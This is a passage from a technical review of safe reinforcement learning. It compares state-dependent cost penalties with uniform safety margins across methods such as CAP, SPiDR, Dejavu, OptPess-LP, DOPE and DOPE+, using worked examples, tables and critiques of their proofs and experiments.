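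Gradient methods can also stop at a poor policy when the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, using an example with only two models in which a change of action improves the objective under one model and worsens the constraint under the other. Their epigraph method avoids the problem by never adding the gradients. It sets a target for the objective and repeatedly reduces whichever is larger, the shortfall from the target or the constraint violation. An outer search then adjusts the target.

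The paper claimed that this always finds a nearly optimal policy, but its main result is incorrect, according to an erratum. The proof relied on the assumption that the solver could stop only at the best policy. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues found a three-state example with two models in which gradient descent stays close to a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, while another policy has a cost of 0.1. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy in a robust CMDP is NP-hard even with a rectangular set, and that deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard.

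These hardness results concern policies that depend only on the current state, in problems with several constraints. With a single cost budget and a rectangular set, the planner can still check whether a safe policy exists by minimizing the worst-case cost and ignoring the reward. The difficulty comes from combining that cost with reward or with further constraints.

Ma, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, extends CRPO, the solver without a Lagrange multiplier, by tracking the highest worst-case reward of any acceptable policy so far. Whenever an acceptable policy's worst-case reward falls below this record, RRPO increases the reward. After $T$ updates, the loss of reward is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation distance between two of its models. The permitted constraint violation also includes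 such a term.

More computation cannot remove the diameter terms, which Ma, Chen and colleagues added after readers found an error in an earlier proof. The guarantee is therefore weakest when model uncertainty is large. They describe RRPO as faster than the epigraph method when the set is small, but that comparison relies on the earlier, incorrect guarantee.

Ganguly and Ghosh instead let the policy depend on the remaining budget. Their algorithm estimates the model by sampling every state-action pair, places balls of a known, fixed radius around the estimates, and plans backwards from the last step. For episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that on the order of $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^5/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, keep both the loss of reward and the constraint violation below $\epsilon$. With 64 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon=1$, that is about 800 million samples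 before constants and logarithms. The bound is for solving the robust problem, so the policy's safety still depends on the chosen radius.

Their argument makes the doubtful assumption that the best policy meets the remaining budget in expectation from every state where this is possible. The original constraint limits only the average total cost of an episode. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the robot lands with equal chance in one of two streets. A delivery costs 1 in either street, but earns 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the robot delivers only in the first street, it meets the budget and earns 0.5 on average. The stricter rule allows an expected cost of 0.5 in each street, so the robot delivers half of the time in both and earns 0.275 on average. This example has no uncertainty set, so the two problems differ even when the model is exact. The sample bound may therefore hold only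 for the stricter problem.

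## Setting the strength of pessimism and checking the resulting policy

Every method so far leaves a number for the designer to choose, such as a margin, a radius or a multiplier on the penalty. A planner that uses a cost penalty works with the cost

$$c(s,a)+\kappa\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$, which is computed from visit counts or disagreement between models, determines how the penalty varies between states. As the agent gathers data, $u$ shrinks where the model improves. Changing the pessimism scale $\kappa$ ($\lambda$ in SPiDR) multiplies the penalty by the same factor everywhere, so an experiment that varies only $\kappa$ provides no evidence about whether caution should differ between states.

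### The scale and the Lagrange multiplier

Let $U(\pi)$ now stand for the total discounted $u$ before scaling. A solver with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ maximises

$$J_r(\pi,\hat p)-\nu\big(J_c(\pi,\hat p)+\kappa\,U(\pi)-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\nu$ prices the whole constraint, in units of reward per unit of cost, while $\kappa$ affects only the allowance for model error. Doubling all rewards doubles $\nu$ and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. The solver can find $\nu$ by itself, by raising it until the penalized cost in the model is down to $d$. It can't find $\kappa$ this way, because the right $\kappa$ depends on real costs, which do not appear in the expression. If $\kappa$ is too small, the solver converges as usual, but to a policy that breaks the budget in reality. (As and colleagues use the letter $\lambda$ for both numbers and mark the multiplier with the subscript PD.)

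If $\kappa$ is too large, no policy meets the constraint. A policy stays within the budget only if $\kappa \le (d-J_c(\pi,\hat p))/U(\pi)$, so the largest usable $\kappa$ is the highest value of this ratio over all policies. The table uses the delivery robot's three routes again, with a budget of 10. The estimator puts the error on the unmapped route at 2, but the true error is 8.

| Route | Cost in the model | Estimate $u$ | Real cost | Reward | Largest usable $\kappa$ |
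|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Mapped | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Unmapped | 5 | 2 | 13 | 10 | 2.5 |

Above $\kappa = 9$, even the slow route's penalized cost exceeds the budget. A primal-dual solver then raises $\nu$ without limit, and CRPO takes only steps that reduce the penalized cost, so it never trains for reward.

### Adjusting the scale from measured cost

CAP sets $\kappa$ by feedback. After each round of training, the agent runs its new policy in the real environment, measures the cost and updates

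$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(\text{measured cost}-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Primal-dual solvers update $\nu$ in the same way, but from the penalized cost in the model. So $\nu$ settles when the penalized forecast equals the budget, and $\kappa$ settles when the real cost does. Ma and colleagues call their rule a proportional-integral controller, after a standard method for steering a machine towards a target. As printed, it contains only the integral part, because $\kappa$ is simply a running sum of past errors.

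Suppose the delivery robot starts with $\kappa=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$ and can measure its expected cost exactly.

| Round | $\kappa$ | Share of trips on the unmapped route | Real cost | Change in $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | all | 13 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | all | 13 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | all | 13 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | two thirds | 11 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | half | 10 | 0 |

The robot ends with the best safe policy, which takes the mapped route on the other half of its trips for a reward of 9. But it broke the budget in four rounds, by 10 units in total. This total is unavoidable under the rule, because raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 3 with a step size of 0.2 takes $2/0.2=10$ units of excess cost, regardless of the number of rounds. A larger step size needs less excess to reach the right value but can overshoot. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\kappa$ alternates between 2.5 and 4 from the second round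 on. The real cost then alternates between 13 and 7, so the robot meets the budget only on average.

Starting with a high $\kappa$ and lowering it is safer than starting low and raising it. In the grid worlds, Ma and colleagues start with a value such as $\kappa=10$ and halve it until the planner finds a solution. For the delivery robot, the planner finds no policy at $\kappa=10$, but at $\kappa=5$ it finds one with a real cost of 6. With $\alpha=0.2$, $\kappa$ then falls towards 3 while the real cost rises towards 10 without exceeding it. A real agent can't count on its cost staying within the limit, because its cost measurements are noisy and even the largest usable $\kappa$ may be too small.

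Feedback also cannot correct an estimate of zero for the unmapped route, because zero times any multiplier is still zero. The robot would keep taking that route on every trip while $\kappa$ rose by 0.6 per round. The same feedback rule could instead adjust a budget margin, which would settle at the smallest safe value regardless of the estimator's output. Feedback can therefore be used with both kinds of pessimism.

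### Fixed and adaptive scales in CAP's tests

In the 100 grid worlds described earlier, each move had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction, and the agent collected 500 samples between plans. With the adaptive scale, the agent produced no unsafe plans and earned almost as much reward as it did when planning without a penalty.

| Scale $\kappa$ | Return | Cost (limit 0.1) | Unsafe plans out of 30 |
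|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The adaptive $\kappa$ took very different values in different worlds, which helps explain why no single fixed value did as well. But the count of zero violations is a little puzzling. CAP's first plan earned more on average than the best safe policy, and Ma and colleagues say this may be because the plan violates the constraint. They also describe $\kappa$ as oscillating on its way down, which implies that the measured cost sometimes exceeded the limit, since the rule raises $\kappa$ only then. Sampling noise could account for both observations. If it doesn't, the count leaves out some violations. CAP's theorem can't resolve this, because it requires a large fixed penalty, whereas the feedback rule keeps lowering $\kappa$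 until the agent uses its whole budget.

Ma and colleagues then tried two harder tasks. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose cost is its speed, with a limit at half the speed of an expert. In Car-Racing, the agent receives only images of a track from above. Each step on which a wheel skids adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is zero. The table gives results after 100,000 steps (100 episodes) of HalfCheetah and 200,000 steps (200 episodes) of Car-Racing, with return and cost averaged over the last ten episodes.

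| Method | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Unsafe episodes | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive $\kappa$ | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| $\kappa=10$ | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| $\kappa=1$ | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| $\kappa=0.1$ | 1,774 | 180 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| $\kappa=0$ | 1,588 | 198 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
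| PPO-Lagrangian | 670 | 98 | 0 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101.3 |

On HalfCheetah, a fixed $\kappa$ of 1 was slightly safer than the adaptive scale, with no unsafe episodes, but its return was 25% lower. The fixed values tested were a factor of ten apart, so a value between 0.1 and 1 might have matched the adaptive result. The advantage of feedback is that the designer doesn't have to search for that value.

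These tests compare fixed and adaptive scales for CAP's state-dependent penalty and do not include a uniform margin. HalfCheetah would also be a poor task for comparing state-dependent and uniform pessimism, because the reward is almost the same as the agent's speed, which is also the cost. The agent therefore becomes safer mainly by running more slowly, and a lower cost budget might achieve that just as well.

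PPO-Lagrangian needed a million steps to reach a similar result on HalfCheetah (a return of 1,437 at a cost of 151), and 108 of its 1,000 episodes were unsafe during training. It learns without a model, so the comparison mixes the benefit of having a model with that of the penalty. The row for $\kappa=0$ isolates the effect of the penalty by keeping the model and removing the penalty, and 80 of its 100 episodes were unsafe.

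In Car-Racing, adapting $\kappa$ produced three times as many unsafe episodes as fixing it at 1, and 3.5 times the return. Because the limit was zero, $\kappa$ could only rise from its starting value of 0.1, as a Lagrange multiplier would under the same limit. The agent did most of the exploration from which it learned to drive while $\kappa$ was still low. PPO-Lagrangian learned to stand still. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports 101.3 unsafe episodes for PPO-Lagrangian and 93.3 for CAP in its table, but according to its appendix CAP had more.

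### SPiDR's choice of λ

An agent that must be safe on its first real run can't wait for cost feedback. As and colleagues choose $\lambda$ in three steps.

1. In simulation, record the typical size of the disagreement $v$. The order of magnitude is enough.
2. Choose candidate values of $\lambda$ near $1/v$, which makes the penalty about as large as the highest cost of a single step, assuming that this is about 1.
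3. On the real robot, start with the largest candidate and lower $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the budget.

Like the run from $\kappa=5$ above, this approaches the budget from the safe side. The first run is safe only if the largest candidate is large enough. According to As and colleagues, a designer can judge this from knowledge of the simulator's quality.

The second step can also produce a $\lambda$ that is far too large. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 100 over a long episode, and many constraint limits are much smaller. Tangri and Calliess ran into this when tuning SPiDR for three simulated tasks with limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. In the third task, IcyLake, an agent crosses a small frozen grid, and each visit to an icy tile counts 1 toward the limit. The suggested $\lambda$ for this task was 120, which left no policy within the limit. They therefore required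 $\lambda$ to be small enough that some policy could meet the penalized constraint in the simulator. Their final values were 0.1, 0.1 and 5, roughly 7 to 70 times smaller than the suggested ones. They chose these values by testing each candidate on three versions of the target environment, so they too relied on feedback from outside the training simulator.

As and colleagues tested how sensitive the results are to $\lambda$ on a cartpole that must keep its pole balanced. They tried nine values from 0 to 0.95 and varied how much the motor gear differed between simulators. With $\lambda=0.6$, the policy met the budget at every level of variation they tested, but lost some reward. With another learning algorithm and solver on the same task, the policy exceeded the budget at $\lambda=0$ and met it at $\lambda=1$. On the real race car, the lowest positive value they tried, 45, was safe, so a lower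 one may be too. These values don't carry over between tasks because $v$ depends on each robot's units and dynamics.

Each reduction of $\lambda$ on the real robot requires retraining, and the new policy may behave differently from the last. The earlier trials provide no direct evidence that the new policy is safe, and a few new trials provide little. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, allows an error in the average cost of 55% of the cost's full range after five trials and 39% after ten. Testing several policies in turn also raises the risk of accepting an unsafe one. If that risk is 5% per test, it can reach 25% over five tests.

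### Testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, tests every new policy before it controls the real system, using only data from a baseline policy that is already running there safely. The baseline's real costs are re-weighted to estimate those of the candidate. Suppose the delivery robot's baseline crosses the wet tiles on 20% of trips and a candidate would do so on 40%. A trip across the tiles costs 10 on average and any other trip costs 2. The baseline's average cost is 3.6. To estimate the candidate's, count each recorded trip across the tiles $0.4/0.2=2$ times and every other trip $0.6/0.8=0.75$ times, which gives

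$$0.2\times 2\times 10+0.8\times 0.75\times 2=5.2.$$

The ratio for each action is its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Over many steps, a cost's weight is the product of the ratios for all actions up to that point. The expected value of the weighted cost equals the candidate's expected cost, even though the candidate has never run. The calculation uses only the two policies' action probabilities and the real costs, so an inaccurate simulator cannot bias it.

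Products of many ratios can become enormous, so Dejavu caps each product at $e\approx 2.7$. The weighted cost $X$ of a recorded trajectory then has a largest possible value $w$. The test works like a series of bets that the candidate is safe. It starts with a capital of 1, and after each trajectory it multiplies the capital by

$$1+b\Big(\frac{d}{w}-\frac{X}{w}\Big),$$

where the size $b$ of the bet may depend only on earlier trajectories. Low costs increase the capital and high costs reduce it. If the candidate is unsafe, $X$ exceeds $d$ on average, so the capital does not grow in expectation. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta_k$ to at most $\delta_k$, the error probability allowed for test $k$. The candidate passes when the capital reaches $1/\delta_k$. Equivalently, an upper confidence bound on its cost has fallen to the budget.

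Since the bound holds for any number of trajectories at once, the operator can check after each small batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. The operator can also give up after a fixed number of new trajectories, or earlier if the capital is unlikely to grow fast enough. Giving up too soon discards a good candidate but can't make the system unsafe.

### One error budget for all tests

A system that keeps improving its policy may run tests indefinitely, so their error probabilities must add up to a finite total. Tangri and Calliess allow a total of 0.075 in their experiments and release it in shares of $\frac12$, $\frac16$, $\frac1{12}$ and so on. If each test received one share, the tenth would have an allowance of about 0.0007 and need a capital of nearly 1,500.

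To avoid this, a test that promotes a candidate passes its allowance to the next test. This is valid because the guarantee fails as soon as any unsafe policy runs, so only the first mistake matters. If the promoted candidate was safe, its test made no mistake and the allowance is still available, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed. After nine promotions in a row, the tenth test has an allowance of about 0.042 and needs a capital of only 24.

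When a candidate fails, the baseline stays the same, so the next candidate can use the same data. Promoting a candidate changes the baseline, and data collection starts again. Another 0.025 covers the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10% if the assumptions hold.

### What the guarantee assumes

The recorded trajectories must be independent and share the same starting distribution and dynamics. This excludes data from a robot that wears out or a building that gets busier. The first policy must be safe or pass a test on its own data. The baseline must sometimes take each action that the candidate would take, because the recorded data carry no information about actions that never occurred.

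Dejavu requires the candidate to be trained and selected without data or test results from the current baseline, though data from earlier baselines are allowed. Its guarantee therefore no longer applies if an operator sets $\kappa$ from the current baseline's measured cost and then tests the resulting policy on the same trajectories.

The most doubtful assumption is that the products of ratios never exceed the cap. When they do, the cap lowers the estimated cost, which makes an unsafe candidate look safer. Tangri and Calliess provide a check, the average weight that remains after capping, which equals 1 if the assumption holds. In their experiments it was 0.80 for a simulated runner, 0.92 for a robot driving among hazards and 0.98 for IcyLake, so the assumption failed in all three. If the same weight were lost at every step, their bound would allow the test to underestimate the cost by about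 20 for the runner (limit 5), 8 for the driving robot (limit 8) and 1.3 for IcyLake (limit 1.4). The bound is smaller if the weight is lost mostly late in an episode, where costs are discounted more heavily. Either way, the theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, so evidence of safety has to come from their measured results.

Capping each ratio separately would be worse. Some well-known algorithms cap each step's ratio at 1, but with that cap the estimate could never exceed the baseline's cost, however dangerous the candidate is.

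A smaller problem is that the test adds an allowance of $\gamma^H c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ for costs incurred after a recorded trajectory of $H$ steps ends. This allowance is negligible for 1,000 steps, but for IcyLake's 100 steps it would be 36.6, and no candidate could pass under a limit of 1.4. The experiments presumably treat the 100-step episode as complete.

### How pessimism affects the data needed

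A safe candidate passes sooner if it has more slack $s$, the distance between its expected weighted cost and the budget. Leaving out the small allowance for later costs, Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of trajectories is at least

$$2\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta_k}\,\cdot\,\frac{w-d}{s},$$

and more if the weighted costs vary a lot. For the runner, $w$ is about 272, and the first test has an allowance of 0.01875. The formula then gives the following minimum, if the cap causes no underestimate.

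| Candidate's real cost (limit 5) | Slack | Expected trajectories, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 424 |
| 2 | 3 | 707 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,061 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,122 |

Even a policy that never incurs cost needs more than 400 trajectories of 1,000 steps each to pass the test. Tangri and Calliess stop a test after 1,024 new trajectories, so the first candidate needs a real cost below about 2.9 to have a good chance of passing. The test therefore adds its own uniform margin, which shrinks as the operator collects more data.

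A poor simulator makes the test slower. If it predicts a cost of 2 for a candidate whose real cost is 3, the minimum rises from 707 to 1,061 trajectories. If the real cost is above 5, the probability that the candidate passes is still at most $\delta_k$.

The form of pessimism matters for the same reason. In the three-route example, the best safe margin earns a reward of about 7.8 but uses the whole budget of 10, so it would never be expected to pass the test. A planner with accurate penalties can earn the same reward at a real cost below 7 by taking the mapped route on nearly every trip, so state-dependent pessimism would need much less data for the same reward. With poor penalties, uniform pessimism could have the advantage. The safety guarantee is the same either way, because the test does not depend on how the designer produced the candidate.

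A candidate close to the baseline also needs less data, because its ratios stay near 1 and its weighted costs vary less. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalize each candidate during training for departing from the baseline.

### Dejavu's experiments

The training simulators were deliberately more optimistic than the simulated target environments. In IcyLake, for example, a move succeeded half the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in the target. With 20 random seeds per task, Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure rate on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% limit at 95% confidence, since even zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

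CPO, trained directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe policies. HCPI, an earlier method that also tests candidate policies on a baseline's data, was safe but barely improved on its starting policy. SPiDR, which deployed every retrained policy without a test, was safe on all three tasks but earned less than Dejavu.

Dejavu needed a lot of data to achieve this safety, averaging 9.57 million steps in the target environment for the runner, 8.65 million for the driving robot and 0.80 million for IcyLake. At 20 steps per second, the runner's steps would take about five and a half days of continuous running. SPiDR used no steps in the target environment apart from the trials for tuning $\lambda$, which Tangri and Calliess do not count. For the runner and the driving robot, they also penalized each SPiDR policy twice as strongly for departing from the previous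 one, which may have slowed SPiDR's improvement. The difference in reward is therefore weak evidence against SPiDR's penalty.

Dejavu trained its candidate policies without a safety margin. A candidate that uses the whole budget in an optimistic simulator exceeds it in reality and should fail the test. The candidates that passed presumably did so because they stayed close to a cautious baseline, and passing this way becomes harder as the baseline approaches the limit. Adding pessimism during training would leave later candidates more room below the limit. Tangri and Calliess point out that SPiDR could supply the candidates for their test, but they did not try the combination.

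## Learning online: how pessimism affects exploration and data needs

An agent that learns while it works has to collect its own data, and a state-dependent penalty affects which data it collects. If the delivery robot has never used a corridor, its visit count there is zero and the penalty is large, so the planner keeps the robot away. The count then stays at zero and the penalty never shrinks, even if the corridor is the best route.

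Algorithms for this setting usually add optimism about reward, in the form of a bonus on the predicted reward of rarely tried actions, to encourage the robot to try them. They usually also add a strictly safe baseline policy, which the robot can run while the penalties are still so large that no policy meets the constraint.

### Counting lost reward and broken limits

Most of this work assumes a finite number of states and actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, without discounting. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no episode totals more than $H$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the budget and $\pi_k$ the policy that the agent runs in episode $k$. The regret is the reward lost by not having used $\pi^*$ from the start:

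$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*,p^*)-J_r(\pi_k,p^*)\big).$$

If regret grows as $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

Constraint violation has two common definitions,

$$\text{signed: }\max\Big(0,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k,p^*)-d\big)\Big),\qquad \text{hard: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,J_c(\pi_k,p^*)-d\big).$$

Suppose the robot's expected cost alternates between 13 and 7 from one episode to the next, with a budget of 10. The signed violation never exceeds 3, because each episode at 7 offsets one at 13, while the hard violation grows by 3 every second episode.

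### OptPess-LP: a penalty on each state and action

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analyses both forms of pessimism. Its state-dependent algorithm, OptPess-LP, requires a baseline policy with a known cost of $d-\xi$, where $\xi$ is the gap to the budget $d$, although an extension works without knowing that cost.

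1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transitions from past episodes, and count how often the agent has tried each action in each state at each step of the episode. Call this count $n$.
2. Add a penalty of $(1+H|\mathcal S|)\sqrt{Z/n}$ to the estimated cost, where $Z$ grows only logarithmically with $K$ and the size of the problem.
3. Add a bonus to the estimated reward that is $1+4H/\xi$ times as large as the penalty.
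4. If the baseline's penalized cost in the model is at least $d-\xi/2$, run the baseline.
5. Otherwise, use a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a penalized cost of at most $d$, and run it.

The 1 in the penalty accounts for error in the estimated cost of the step. The term $H|\mathcal S|$ accounts for error in the estimated transitions, since each of the $|\mathcal S|$ next-state probabilities may be off by $\sqrt{Z/n}$ and landing in a different state can change the future cost by up to $H$.

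The size of the bonus follows from a mixing argument. Suppose $\pi^*$ uses the whole budget and collects a penalty of $U$, so that its penalized cost is $d+U$. The robot can still run $\pi^*$ on a share $\alpha$ of episodes and the baseline on the rest. If the baseline's own penalty is negligible, this mixture meets the constraint when

$$\alpha(d+U)+(1-\alpha)(d-\xi)\le d,\quad\text{so the largest share is}\quad \alpha=\frac{\xi}{\xi+U}.$$

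The mixture may earn up to $(1-\alpha)H$ less than $\pi^*$. A bonus of $b$ times the penalty adds $\alpha bU$ to the mixture's predicted reward, which offsets that loss if $b=H/\xi$. The factor of 4 in OptPess-LP accounts for the baseline's penalty, among other things.

With this bonus, the policy the planner chooses has a predicted reward at least as high as the real reward of $\pi^*$. Each episode's regret is therefore at most the amount by which the planner overestimates the chosen policy's reward. That amount is large only if the robot visits poorly known places, and each visit reduces later penalties and bonuses there. Since $1/\sqrt n$ summed over $N$ visits is about $2\sqrt N$, the total regret grows as $\sqrt K$.

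With probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP has no violation in any episode, and its regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|K}\Big)$$

plus a term that does not grow with $K$, apart from logarithms. The notation $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

### OptPess-PrimalDual: a margin that shrinks

The paper's other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, does not need the baseline policy itself. It only needs to know that some policy has a cost of $d-\xi$. Its steps are:

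1. Estimate the model as before, but subtract the uncertainty term from the cost instead of adding it. Add the same term to the reward.
2. Lower the budget by a margin $\varepsilon_k$, which is roughly $5H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|}\sqrt{\log(k/\delta')/k}$ in episode $k$, where $\delta'$ is $\delta$ divided by a number that depends on the problem's size.
3. Run the policy that maximises optimistic reward minus $\nu$ times optimistic cost.
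4. Add the policy's optimistic cost plus $\varepsilon_k-d$ to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The next multiplier $\nu$ is this total divided by $\xi H\sqrt{k}$, with $k$ now the number of the next episode.

The uncertainty term has the opposite sign from the penalty in OptPess-LP. Rarely tried actions get low cost estimates, so a higher $\nu$ makes them more attractive. All the caution comes from the margin $\varepsilon_k$, which is the same for every state and action.

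This margin can shrink on a fixed schedule while some corridor remains unvisited because it covers the total error over all episodes. In the proof, the underestimates of cost add up to at most about $8H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|K\log K}$, since each visit reduces later errors in the same place. The margins add up to about $10H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|K\log K}$, which is enough to cancel both these errors and the growth of the running total in step 4. But in a single episode the robot may enter a place it has never seen, where the error can be much larger than $\varepsilon_k$. The margin therefore limits only the signed violation, which stays below a constant however large $K$ becomes. The leading term of the regret is the same as for OptPess-LP.

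The constant can be very large. In a small task with three states, two actions, six steps, a budget of 3, a gap of 2.4 and $\delta=0.05$, the margin exceeds the whole budget for more than 5 million episodes and falls to half the gap only after about 36 million. The violation bound includes those 36 million episodes multiplied by $H-d=3$, the most by which any policy can exceed the budget in one episode, so it gives no information until then.

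### What the equal bounds leave open

The equal regret bounds do not show that the two forms of pessimism perform equally well, because the algorithms also differ in other ways. OptPess-LP starts with a safe policy, treats uncertain costs pessimistically, solves the constrained problem in full before each episode and avoids hard violations. OptPess-PrimalDual has no safe policy to start from, treats uncertain costs optimistically, adjusts its multiplier once per episode and limits only signed violations. A test of the form of pessimism alone would keep all of these features the same.

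A bound also depends on how it was proved. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) trace the extra regret in this line of work to a proof step that multiplies every transition error by $H$, the largest possible future reward. The same step gives a suboptimal bound in problems without constraints, so the looseness does not come from pessimism.

The form of pessimism does affect how soon the robot can improve its routes. To rule out hard violations, a uniform margin would have to be large enough for the least-visited place that any allowed policy might reach. A state-dependent penalty like the one in OptPess-LP can stay large there while it shrinks along the routes the robot uses. The robot can then improve familiar routes before it has explored the whole building, while keeping every episode within the budget.

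### DOPE: more optimism and a smaller penalty

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2022), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it ran the baseline for very long periods. They attributed this to excessive pessimism about cost, so their algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism. It builds a set of transition models consistent with the data and chooses the most favourable one together with the policy. The penalties are large enough to cover the difference between this model and the true one. DOPE first runs the baseline for a set number of episodes, on the order of $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^4/\xi^2$. Like OptPess-LP, it has no hard violation, with high probability.

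DOPE also has a smaller penalty. OptPess-LP allows every next-state probability the same error, $\sqrt{Z/n}$, which adds up to $|\mathcal S|\sqrt{Z/n}$. DOPE uses a bound that depends on the estimated probability $\hat p$ and is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, these errors add up to at most about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n}$. This reduces the penalty by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$, which matches the improvement in the regret bound. Bura and colleagues attribute that improvement to double optimism, whereas a later paper on DOPE+ attributes it to the smaller penalty.

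Their experiments compared DOPE with OptPess-LP, with OptCMDP, which has no pessimism, and, in one task, with AlwaysSafe, which tightens the constraint by a heuristic. They averaged results over 20 runs and set the baseline's cost at a fifth of the budget. The first task, the small one used above, has three states in a circle. At each of six steps, the agent either moves on at no cost or stays, which costs 1 and earns the number of the state. (Bura and colleagues call this number a cost to minimise, but then always moving would trivially be the best policy.) DOPE had the lowest regret of the methods that stayed within the budget. OptPess-LP kept using the baseline policy for a long time, and OptCMDP violated the constraint.

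The penalty formulas may explain much of this. With $\delta=0.05$ and 400,000 episodes planned, OptPess-LP's penalties keep it on the baseline for about 210,000 episodes. DOPE's penalties become small enough for the baseline to meet the constraint after about 7,000 episodes. Transitions in this task are deterministic, so the estimated probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the main part of DOPE's transition penalty disappears. This calculation leaves out the second kind of optimism.

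In the second task, a device plays media from a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, it requests either fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or slow service, which does so with probability 0.1. It should avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then roughly as $\sqrt K$, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly at the end. OptCMDP had lower regret than either but again broke the constraint. These experiments show that the size of a state-dependent penalty matters a great deal, but they include no method with only a uniform margin.

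### DOPE+: allowing for errors over a whole episode

In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) present DOPE+, which works like DOPE but reduces the penalty further. They write DOPE's transition penalty as $2H$ times the total error $\epsilon$ in the next-state probabilities. The factor of 2 is included because the true model and the planner's chosen model can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. The factor of $H$ comes from assuming that landing in the wrong state could change the future cost by as much as $H$ at every step.

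That can't happen at every step of the same episode, because the total cost is at most $H$. The variance of this total is the sum of the variances that the individual transitions contribute. Bounding each contribution separately by $H^2$ gives $H^3$ over the episode, but Yu, Lee and colleagues prove that the sum is at most $2H^2$. On average, a transition therefore contributes a variance of order $H$, or a typical change in future cost of order $\sqrt H$. This lets them replace $2H\epsilon$ with

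$$8\sqrt H\,\epsilon \;+\; 4|\mathcal S|\sqrt{\frac{H|\mathcal A|}{K}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{HK/|\mathcal A|}\,\ln(H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|K/\delta)+\eta}{n-1},$$

where $\eta$ does not depend on the state or action, and the last denominator is never less than 1. This is the formula in their 2024 preprint; in the published version, the bound depends on the estimated transition model, which the planner can optimise.

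The first term is smaller than DOPE's only for episodes longer than 16 steps. The middle term is the same for all states and actions, so it acts as a uniform margin. In the test task, which has three states, two actions, 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, the middle term lowers the budget by about 6.2. DOPE+ therefore combines both forms of pessimism, but the improvement in the regret bound comes from the reduction in the state-dependent term.

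They also noticed a gap in DOPE's proof, which assumes that the penalty never increases, even though it can rise when new data change the estimated probabilities. To fix this, they use a slightly larger penalty that depends only on the visit count.

On a modified version of the three-state task, averaged over five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint. The experiment almost certainly did not use the formula above as printed. The constant $\eta$ includes $10^4H^2|\mathcal S|^2$ times a squared logarithm, which would make the penalty more than 100,000 per step even after 200,000 visits. The test therefore supports using a smaller penalty in practice, but not the specific penalty in the safety proof.

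### Safe PSRL: a margin without bonuses

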